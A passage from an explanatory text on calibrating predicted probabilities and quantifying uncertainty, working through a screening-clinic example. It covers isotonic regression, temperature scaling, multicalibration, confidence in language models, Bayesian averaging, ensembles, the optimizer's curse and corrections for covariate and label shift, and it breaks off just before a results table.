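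Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The usual algorithm sorts the calibration cases by score and uses each case's outcome as its initial value. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the algorithm merges the two groups of cases and gives them the average of all their outcomes, repeating this until no value is higher than the next. Suppose five patients, in order of score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The second and third merge to 1/2, which is still above the fourth, so all three merge to 1/3. The final values are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. A new patient with a very low score would get a probability of 0 based on one person's outcome, which shows why the method needs many cases.

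*Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2005) compared both methods on ten kinds of model and eight two-class problems. Support vector machines and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave too few probabilities near 0 and 1. Random forests, which average many trees, sometimes did too, because when a patient's true probability is 0, an error in any single tree pulls the average above 0. Naive Bayes gave too many probabilities near 0 and 1, as Elkan had observed.

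Platt's curve suited the boosted trees and support vector machines, whose reliability diagrams were S-shaped. It did not fit naive Bayes, for which isotonic regression worked better given enough data. With fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases, Platt scaling had the lower squared error for all nine kinds of model in that comparison. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good. After correction, boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities. Neural networks were well calibrated from the start, and correction made them slightly worse.

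### Temperature scaling and later neural networks

By 2017, neural networks were larger, more accurate and no longer well calibrated. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) measured expected calibration errors (ECEs) mostly between 0.04 and 0.10 on image and text problems. On photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for a much older five-layer network. The newer network was more accurate than the older one, but its confidence exceeded its accuracy.

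In Guo and colleagues' explanation, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce its log loss on them further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss got worse, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities became less reliable. Deeper and wider networks had worse calibration, as did networks trained with less weight decay, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes.

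They found that the best correction was usually the simplest. Temperature scaling divides all the network's raw scores by one number T before the softmax step:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T).

Developers choose the T that minimises log loss on held-out cases. With two classes, setting T = 2 replaces each patient's odds with their square root, so odds of 9:1 become 3:1 and a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.75. Fitting T reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013, whereas isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.050. A more flexible extension of Platt scaling, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, overfitted the 5,000 calibration images and raised the ECE to 0.255.

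Temperature scaling never changes which class is most probable, so it leaves accuracy unchanged. It also cannot move a probability across 0.5, so it could not correct the model that gives 0.6 when it should give 0.3. It can still change whom the clinic treats, because the clinic's threshold is 0.1. At T = 2, a patient's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.19, and the patient gets treatment.

Accurate networks are not always overconfident. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that the newest designs, including vision transformers, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. The amount of pretraining data hardly affected calibration. After temperature scaling, one network had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images.

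In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that still newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their confidence implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than a vision transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error, or ECE (0.094 versus 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016.

Blur, noise and other corruptions generally raise confidence relative to accuracy, so they made the older networks more overconfident but brought the newer, underconfident ones closer to calibration. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removed this benefit. For one network, EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE on the most severely corrupted images by 0.034. Among networks adapted to four kinds of medical images, however, both older and newer convolutional designs were better calibrated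 than transformers. A clinic therefore can't infer its model's calibration from the model's age or from results on everyday photographs.

### Which calibration a decision needs

Overall calibration can hide errors that matter to particular patients. Suppose that 100 of the clinic's 300 patients given a probability of 0.3 are under 40. Of these younger patients, 6 are ill, and of the 200 older patients, 84 are ill. The model is calibrated, because 90 of the 300 are ill. But treating the younger patients has a total loss of 94, while not treating them would have a loss of 54.

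Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires a model to be approximately calibrated within each of many specified groups, which can overlap. These might be all the groups defined by combinations of four attributes. The researchers were concerned about discrimination. For example, a lender could give everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The predictions would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but people there who were very likely to repay would still be refused loans.

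Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a stated probability at which the average prediction is wrong by more than a set tolerance, then shifts those predictions towards the observed frequency. Each shift reduces the squared error, so the process ends, and the final model is at least as accurate as the one it started from. The number of labelled cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but rises steeply as the groups get smaller or the tolerance gets tighter. Finding the errors can also take a lot of computation, because in general it is as hard as finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no rule is perfect.

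With multicalibration, the clinic's expected losses are about right within each listed group, though not necessarily for each patient. Multicalibration also gives some protection if the mix of groups changes. If the number of patients under 40 among the 300 at 0.3 rose from 100 to 200, and the frequency of illness within each age group stayed the same, only 18% of the 300 would be ill. The original model would no longer be calibrated, but a model that gave 0.06 to the younger patients and 0.42 to the older ones would be.

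When there are many possible diseases, calibrating only the probability of the most likely diagnosis isn't enough. A model could correctly give a patient a 70% chance of being healthy but divide the remaining 30% wrongly between two diseases that need different treatments. Full calibration requires that, among all patients who get the same list of probabilities, each disease occurs at its listed rate. But there are too many lists to check. For Pathfinder's 51 diseases, even recording only whether each probability was above or below 1% would give more than 10¹⁵ combinations.

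*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposed decision calibration, which considers only people choosing among a limited number of actions. It requires the losses each person calculates from the predictions to match the losses they would have under the true probabilities. The number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes, and the method improved decisions in tests on skin lesions and ImageNet. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) found that with only two actions, the computation may be impractical even when there is enough data.

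Developers who don't know the users' losses might aim for a low Brier score. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, proved that no single scoring rule can protect every user. For example, suppose a model gives the clinic's 300 higher-risk patients 0.3 but the other 700 patients 0.15 instead of 1/70. Its Brier score is 0.086, better than the 0.090 for giving everybody 0.1. A second clinic considers a missed case six times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so its treatment threshold is 1/7, or about 0.143. Using the model's probabilities, it would treat everybody, at a loss of 0.9 per person, whereas giving everybody 0.1 would lead it to treat nobody, at a loss of 0.6.

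A user's regret is how much worse they do by following the forecasts than by always taking the single action that would have been best in hindsight. U-calibration measures the largest regret across all users whose losses stay within fixed limits. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a forecasting method whose total regret after T forecasts grows only in proportion to √T, so the regret per forecast shrinks towards zero. Forecasts don't have to be calibrated to achieve this, and methods that require calibration provably take longer. But the guarantee is modest, because a model that gives every patient the true prevalence also has no regret by this measure.

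### How language models express confidence

Users of a language model can measure its confidence in an answer in three ways. They can combine the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of its response, ask it to state its confidence, or have it answer the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. None of these measures necessarily equals the probability that the answer is correct. A token's probability, for instance, also depends on how many other ways there are to phrase the same answer.

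Overconfidence can also lead a user to accept answers that lower the expected score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, so that answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of 0.75. If a model states 0.8 but is right 60% of the time, accepting its answer has an expected score of 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics and factual questions. The average ECE was 0.197 for token probabilities, 0.268 for stated confidence and 0.090 for agreement with 100 further answers. Correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones about 84% of the time with agreement, compared with 66% for token probabilities and 64% for stated confidence.

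Token probabilities and stated confidence both looked better calibrated on easier tasks. A model that is always 95% confident will seem calibrated on questions it gets right 95% of the time, much as the model that gives every patient a probability of 0.1 is calibrated for the clinic as a whole. On harder questions, the model's accuracy falls while its confidence stays at 95%.

Agreement among repeated samples isn't always the best calibrated of the three. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, reports that Qwen3-VL-8B had a calibration error of 0.214 with repeated sampling and 0.180 with stated confidence. Platt scaling and isotonic regression reduced both to about 0.10. These corrections were fitted and tested on different parts of the same pool of questions.

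### Post-training and confidence

Zollo and colleagues write that post-training, the further training of a language model to follow instructions or solve problems, tends to make reasoning models overconfident. One reason is the right-or-wrong reward that Damani and colleagues criticised. Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that when Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on science questions, its ECE reached its minimum early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Two image classifiers showed the same pattern.

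Stopping at that early point would sacrifice some accuracy, so Xie and colleagues instead keep a copy of the early model and penalise later versions for moving too far from its predictions. Using the confidence of the model from before post-training is less promising, as the result was poorly calibrated when Zollo and colleagues tried it.

Another approach is to train the model to state better confidences, as Damani and colleagues did with a squared-loss reward. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state one confidence before reasoning and another after. Training it on mathematics problems also improved its calibration on graduate-level science questions and trivia, although errors remained.

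### Carrying a correction to new questions

Zollo and colleagues also developed a correction that needs no answer key. They had a model answer each of 400 questions twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed. They then used isotonic regression to convert token probabilities into expected rates of agreement, so that a new question needed only one answer. In a second version, they trained a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's internal state, then corrected the classifier's output in the same way.

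They fitted both versions on one set of questions and tested them on another. For the language test, they fitted on some languages and tested on others, for example by separating Romance languages from the rest. The table gives the average ECE.

| Source of confidence | Maths, same set | Maths, other set | Factual, same set | Factual, other set | Maths, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
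| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Token probabilities, corrected | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Classifier of internal state, corrected | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

The corrected token probabilities worked fairly well in other languages, but on a different set of mathematics problems their error tripled and was higher than with no correction. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between data sets, which would be a concept shift for the fitted function. The classifier was more reliable, but on the other mathematics set it was only slightly better than the uncorrected probabilities.

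Agreement among 100 answers hardly changed, because it involves no fitted function that could go out of date. But it takes a lot of compute, and it measures only consistency. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the agreement score will be high, and so will any corrected probability learned from agreement.

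## Uncertainty about the model itself

Calibration tests have little data on kinds of patients who rarely appear in the records, and models that fit the records equally well can disagree about these patients. Suppose two models have the same log loss on the screening clinic's records, which include hardly anyone over 80. For a patient over 80, one model gives a probability of disease of 0.05 and the other gives 0.4. Training normally produces only one of these models. A doctor who sees only the 0.05 would leave the patient untreated, without knowing that another model fits the records equally well and gives a probability high enough to justify treatment.

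### Averaging over models

The Bayesian solution is to keep all the candidate models and assign probabilities to them. Before looking at the data D, the clinic gives each model θ a prior probability P(θ). Bayes' theorem then gives each model a posterior probability,

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ),

where P(D | θ) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded outcomes, and the sign ∝ means that the products still have to be rescaled to sum to 1. The prediction for a new patient is the average of the models' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities:

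P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | D), summed over all models.

Bayesian model averaging weights each model's prediction by that model's posterior probability. Suppose a clinic has two models, one giving people over 80 a 0.05 probability of disease and the other 0.4, and it treats people whose probability is above 0.1. The clinic gives each model a prior probability of 1/2, then tests three people over 80 and finds them all healthy. That result has probability 0.95³ = 0.86 under the first model and 0.6³ = 0.22 under the second, so their posterior probabilities are about 0.8 and 0.2. The average prediction is (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.12, so the clinic would treat a person over 80, whereas it would not if it used only the best-fitting model. If the next 27 people over 80 are healthy too, the posterior probability of the second model falls to about one in a million, and the average is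 almost exactly 0.05.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

More records can settle which model is right, but they can't settle whether a patient with a true probability of 0.3 is ill. Researchers call what more records can remove model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, and the rest data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. They often measure both with entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability q is

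H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when its probability is 0.5. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, data uncertainty is the average entropy of their separate predictions, and model uncertainty is the difference between the two. This difference is the mutual information between the model and the outcome, which measures how much we would learn, on average, about which model is right by observing one more outcome. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) explains that it is zero when the models' predictions all agree and large when they disagree.

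The table compares two pairs of equally weighted models that give the same average prediction for a patient.

| Predictions | Average | Total uncertainty (bits) | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.05 and 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

Expected loss depends only on the average prediction, so in both cases the clinic treats the patient, with an expected loss of 0.7. The disagreement matters if the clinic can find out more, for example from a study that shows which model is right. When the predictions are 0.05 and 0.55, the clinic would leave the patient untreated if the first model is right, with an expected loss of 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, and treat if the second is right, with an expected loss of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The study would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 per patient. When both models give 0.3,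 it would not reduce the expected loss at all. Researchers use mutual information in this way to decide which cases to label next, which is called active learning.

Disagreement between the models also matters for planning. If both models give a probability of 0.3, the clinic should expect about 30 of 100 such patients to be ill, but if they give 0.05 and 0.55, it should expect either about 5 or about 55.

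### From Bayesian neural networks to deep ensembles

In a neural network, every setting of the weights is a different model, so no computer can add up the predictions of all of them. *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks* (2015) traces attempts to get around this problem to the early 1990s, including work by David MacKay in 1992 and Radford Neal in 1995. MacKay approximated the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights and wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the fit. Neal instead drew samples from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle sliding over the distribution. A simpler sampler, the Langevin algorithm, is ordinary gradient training with random noise added at every step.

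A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on functions instead of weights. It assumes that a function's values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and that values at more similar inputs are more highly correlated. Suppose each patient's value has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the correlation between a recorded patient's value and a new patient's is ρ. If the recorded value is y, measured without noise, the new patient's value has mean ρy and variance 1 − ρ². The variance is 0.19 for a similar patient with ρ = 0.9, and 0.99 for a very different one with ρ = 0.1. Uncertainty grows with distance from the records, but a developer has to decide what counts as similar. Exact calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of records. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found even scalable approximations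 hard to train on 37 million advertising records.

Later methods approximated the posterior less accurately to save computation. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior, such as a separate normal distribution for each weight. Dropout, originally a regularisation method, randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on during prediction and averaging many runs, which they interpreted as approximate Bayesian averaging. In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which need neither a prior nor a posterior. A developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then averages their probabilities. Dietterich likens ensembles to a portfolio and quotes Marvin Minsky's observation that people usually know several ways to do something,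 in case one fails.

Training and running an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation as a single network, and storing it takes ten times as much space. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, but for a language model with billions of weights, even five full training runs usually require too much computation. Keeping a pretrained network fixed and varying only its last layer or a small set of added weights requires less. Because the resulting models have all their other weights in common, they probably make many of the same mistakes.

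Asking one language model the same question many times, as Zollo and colleagues did, takes even less computation. But all the answers come from the same weights, so their variation doesn't show whether another model that fits the training data equally well would answer differently.

Simeone and Romano describe a newer option, the martingale posterior, which replaces the prior with a model that generates plausible further data. The clinic would simulate the outcomes of thousands more patients, fit its model to the real and simulated records together, and repeat this many times. The differences among the fitted models measure the uncertainty. Large pretrained models could make the generator easier to specify than a prior, but a wrong generator will make the measured uncertainty wrong.

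### Tests on corrupted data

Supporters of these methods hoped that models would disagree, and average confidence would fall, on inputs unlike the training data. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by training networks on clean images and testing them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the corrupted test sets for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and for ImageNet.

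| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout in last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

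Ensembles performed best under severe corruption. Doubling the width of a single network didn't help, so the advantage wasn't simply due to having more weights. But every method became less reliable as the corruption increased, and even the ensemble's expected calibration error was above 0.11 on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test sets.

The results also varied with the type of data. Variational inference did best on handwritten digits but was hard to get working on ImageNet. When Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced categories in advertising records, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, no better than the single network's 0.097, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.113. In a test on bacterial DNA that included types absent from training, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 0.9 confidence.

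These networks date from before 2020 and were mostly overconfident, which favours ensembles. An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, while its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. Averaging therefore reduces overconfidence but worsens underconfidence, and Hekler and colleagues found that some newer image classifiers are underconfident. A developer who ensembles such networks should measure the ensemble's calibration instead of relying on the 2019 ranking.

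The methods may have done poorly under corruption because they approximated the Bayesian average too crudely. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised chips, using as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The resulting average had higher accuracy and lower log loss than an ensemble of 50 networks on clean images, but on corrupted images it was the least robust method they tested. When the corruption was intense, even a single ordinary network did better.

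In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why Bayesian averaging can be less accurate than a single network on corrupted images. On the most heavily pixelated images, the Bayesian average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for one conventionally trained network. In their example of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. A weight that always multiplies zero has no effect on the fit, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If noise makes the corner pixels of a test image nonzero, networks sampled from the posterior multiply that noise by random weights. Conventional training with weight decay sets these weights to zero, so a conventional network, or an ensemble of them, ignores the noise. The same problem arises whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant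 throughout the training data.

The clinic could have this problem if its laboratory never measured a blood marker and recorded it as 0 for every patient. Suppose a new laboratory starts measuring the marker and a patient's value is 3. If the marker's weight has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, this value shifts her log odds by a random amount with a standard deviation of 3. If her probability would otherwise be 0.05, the average prediction becomes about 0.20, and the clinic treats her. A conventional model would still give 0.05. That is right if the marker has nothing to do with the disease, but if the marker does matter, the extra uncertainty in the Bayesian average is justified. The old records can't show whether the marker matters, so the answer depends entirely on the prior.

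For images, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights near zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. The prior made the Bayesian average much more robust and often competitive with ensembles, but the average still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast.

### When no model is right

Bayesian averaging can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming too sure of one model. The formula assumes that one of the candidates is correct. Suppose that 15% of the clinic's patients over 80 are in fact ill, so the 0.05 model and the 0.4 model are both wrong. The clinic starts again with equal priors, tests 100 people over 80 and finds 15 ill. The probability of these outcomes is about 2,600 times as high under the 0.05 model as under the 0.4 model:

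(0.05 / 0.4)¹⁵ × (0.95 / 0.6)⁸⁵ ≈ 2,600.

The posterior probability of the 0.05 model is now 0.9996. The average prediction is 0.05 and the measured model uncertainty is almost zero. The clinic leaves these patients untreated, with an expected loss of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35 each, compared with 0.85 for treatment. Before collecting any data, the clinic would have treated them because the average prediction was 0.225.

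As the data grow, the posterior generally concentrates on the model in the family that is closest to the true distribution, meaning the one with the lowest expected log loss. That model may still be far from the truth, so Simeone and Romano warn that mutual information is a meaningful measure of model uncertainty only if the prior and the models are well specified.

One reply is that the clinic should also check the winning model against the data, because the posterior only compares the candidates with one another. If the 0.05 model were right, fewer than one in a thousand samples of 100 people would include 15 or more who are ill, so a calibration test on the same patients would reveal the error.

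Another approach is to choose the weights by how well the mixture predicts, rather than treat them as probabilities that each model is true. With a weight of 0.71 on the model that predicts 0.05 and 0.29 on the model that predicts 0.4, the mixture predicts 0.15, which is the correct probability. Stacking finds such weights by minimising the mixture's loss on held-out cases.

Generalised Bayesian methods change the posterior itself. They replace the likelihood with any average training loss R̂ and add a number λ that controls how much the data count against the prior:

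Q(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × e^(−λ n R̂(θ)).

With log loss and λ = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. With λ = 0.1, the ratio in favor of the 0.05 model after 100 patients falls from 2,600 to about 2.2, the average prediction is 0.16, and the clinic treats. But lowering λ only delays the problem, because the ratio is back to 2,600 after 1,000 patients with the same rate of illness.

### The optimizer's curse

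Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that someone who chooses the action with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even when every estimate is right on average.

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate has only a 16% chance of being above 1, but the chance that at least one of the ten is above 1 is 82%. If φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(v) is the probability of a value below v, the expected value of the highest estimate is

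∫ v × 10 φ(v) Φ(v)⁹ dv ≈ 1.54.

On average, the chosen action therefore looks 1.54 better than it is. The excess is 0.85 for three actions and about 2 for thirty.

The excess shrinks when one action is clearly better than the others, because errors then affect the choice less. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three actions whose true values are separated by different amounts. The excess is 0.54 when the separation equals the standard deviation of the errors, and 0.07 when it is three times as large. The original paper reported 0.22 for the first case because of a mistake in the simulation.

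Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the true values have a normal prior with mean m and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the expected true value given an estimate V is

m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m).

In the example with ten equal actions, τ² is 0, so a prior with the right mean pulls every estimate back to 0 and the excess disappears. If the true values differ instead, with m = 0 and τ² = σ² = 1, the highest of ten estimates averages 2.18. The formula halves it to 1.09, which is also the average true value of the chosen action.

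In the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. This holds when all the estimates are equally noisy, because shrinking them by the same proportion leaves their order unchanged. When some are noisier than others, shrinking can change which action ranks highest. Suppose two actions have the same prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 2.5 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.5. Choosing the action with the higher raw estimate would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

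Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction, objected that the right prior isn't obvious and that a poor one could hide old mistakes. When there are many similar actions, a hierarchical model can estimate the prior from the estimates themselves. If the estimates vary no more than their errors would explain, the prior variance τ² is probably close to 0 and the estimates need heavy shrinkage. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its shrinkage method reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and tests at Meta, even when the method's assumptions were substantially wrong.

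New data can remove the bias without any prior. Suppose the clinic compares ten models that all have a true risk of 0.3 per person, testing each on a different 1,000 patients. The standard error of each result is about 0.03, so the lowest of the ten measured risks will be about 0.25 on average. If the clinic then tests that model on new patients from the same population, the expected result is 0.3.

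## Correcting for a changed data distribution and the limits of correction

When a clinic's patient population changes, the clinic can sometimes correct its model without collecting new diagnoses. Every such correction assumes that something has stayed the same, and the clinic usually can't check that assumption without new diagnoses.

### How much risk can rise without correction

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a rule's risk under a new distribution Q is at most

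R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + TV(P, Q),

where P is the old distribution. Changing P into Q means taking probability away from some combinations of input and outcome and adding the same amount to others. The amount moved is the total variation distance, and at worst it all moves from cases with a loss of 0 to cases with a loss of 1. This holds for every kind of shift. It is also the starting point for training methods that prepare for the worst distribution within a set distance.

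The screening clinic's losses go up to 9, so its risk can rise by up to nine times the distance. When the share of patients at 0.3 doubles from 30% to 60%, the distance is 0.3 and the bound allows the risk to rise from 0.3 to 3.0, but it rises only to 0.47. When prevalence falls from 10% to 2% under label shift, the distance is 0.08 and the bound allows a rise of 0.72, but the risk falls to 0.25 because there are fewer cases to miss. Treating nobody would then have a risk of only 0.18, so an upper bound on a rule's risk doesn't show that the rule is still worth using.

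The distance is also hard to measure. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) points out that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions, even for the inputs alone.

### Importance weighting for covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes from p(x) to q(x), but P(y | x) stays the same. The new risk is therefore

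Σ q(x) P(y | x) L(y, h(x)) = Σ p(x) P(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × L(y, h(x)),

summed over all inputs and outcomes. The right-hand side is an average over the old distribution in which each loss has a weight of w(x) = q(x) / p(x). The clinic can therefore estimate its risk on new patients from old records, by giving more weight to the kinds of patient who have become more common. In the example of the older patients, the weights are 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the higher-scoring group and 0.4/0.7 = 0.57 for the rest. The weighted risk is (0.3 × 2 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.57 × 9/70) = 0.47, as before.

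Developers can also train on the weighted losses. Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that, given enough data, these weights are the best choice if the model is too simple to match the true relation between input and outcome. For example, a straight line can approximate a curve well only over part of its range, and weighting makes the line fit best where the new patients are. If the model can match the true relation, unweighted training is best, because it converges on the right probabilities for everyone and makes full use of the records. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between these weights and equal weights.

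In practice, developers have to estimate the weights. One way is to mix equal numbers of old and new records and train a classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a record a probability of 0.8 of being new, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method needs no diagnoses from the new population. Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to adjust sets of predicted outcomes.

The price of weighting is that a few records can dominate the average. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

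n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which equals n if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single record has all the weight. For the older patients it is about 70% of the number of records. But suppose the input is a normally distributed measurement with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean moves by d. The weight is then e^(dx − d²/2), and its average square under the old distribution is e^(d²), so n_eff is approximately n × e^(−d²). For a shift of one standard deviation, 10,000 records are worth about 3,700. For two they are worth about 180, and for three about 1. After a shift of three standard deviations, half of the new patients have values above 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 old records do.

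Small shifts in many measurements add up in the same way. If ten independent measurements each shift by half a standard deviation, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 820. With twenty measurements, it falls to about 67. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting a smaller set of features before weighting, and its experiments on real data support this. But leaving out a feature can violate the assumption behind the weights. If the clinic drops age from its model and its patients get older, the probability of disease at a given blood value may change.

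Large weights also slow down learning. According to *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2023), which draws on bounds by Corinna Cortes and colleagues, the guaranteed error for n records shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) if the weights have an upper limit, but only in proportion to n^(−3/8) if they don't. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many records with a limit and about 6.3 times as many without one. Developers can impose a limit, but then the weighted average no longer equals the new risk exactly.

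Reweighting old records cannot correct for a kind of patient who never appears in them. One start-up used students as its healthy volunteers, so it had no records of healthy older men to reweight.

### Correcting probabilities for label shift

Under label shift, P(x | y) stays the same and the frequencies of the outcomes change from p(y) to q(y). By Bayes' theorem, the old probability of an outcome given x is proportional to p(y) × P(x | y), and the new one is proportional to q(y) × P(x | y). Dividing one by the other removes P(x | y), which nobody needs to know:

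new P(y | x) ∝ old P(y | x) × q(y) / p(y).

Suppose prevalence falls from 10% to 2% and the model gives a patient a 0.3 probability of disease. Multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new to old frequency gives 0.3 × 0.02/0.10 = 0.06 for disease and 0.7 × 0.98/0.90 = 0.762 for health. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a corrected probability of disease of 0.06/0.822 = 0.073. This is below the treatment threshold of 0.1, so treating the patient on the basis of the uncorrected 0.3 adds 0.27 to the expected loss.

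This formula doesn't require retraining, and Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker call it well known in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They focus on the common case where nobody knows the new prevalence. In a case-control study, for example, researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people, so a model trained on them starts from a prevalence of 50%, which is wrong almost everywhere else.

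An old method estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's error rates. At the clinic, 90% of ill people and 23.3% of healthy people get the higher score. If π is the new prevalence, the share of patients with the higher score is 0.9π + 0.233(1 − π). When that share is 24.7% in the new region, π = 0.02.

With 1,000 new patients, however, the standard error of the 24.7% is about 1.4 percentage points, which gives the prevalence estimate a standard error of 2 points. The best action for patients at 0.3 changes when prevalence passes 2.8%, so 1,000 patients are far too few to determine which action is best. With 100,000 patients, the standard error of the prevalence estimate is about 0.2 points.

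The same method works for any number of classes, with one equation for each. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved how fast the method's error shrinks as the data grow. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as its pattern of errors on the old data differs enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution. The method's error grows as the classifier gets worse at telling classes apart. The method fails if the new population contains a class that is absent from the old data.

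Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the probabilities themselves. It starts with the old prevalence, corrects every new patient's probability, averages the results to get a new estimate of prevalence, and repeats with that estimate. For the clinic in the new region, the first two estimates are 8.5% and 7.4%, and later ones gradually approach 2%. Each step makes the new patients' data more probable under the model, but the method relies on the original probabilities being reasonably accurate.

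They tested both methods on artificial data with 20 features. In each of ten runs, they trained a neural network on 500 cases of each class and tested it on samples with prevalences from 10% to 90%. The table gives averages.

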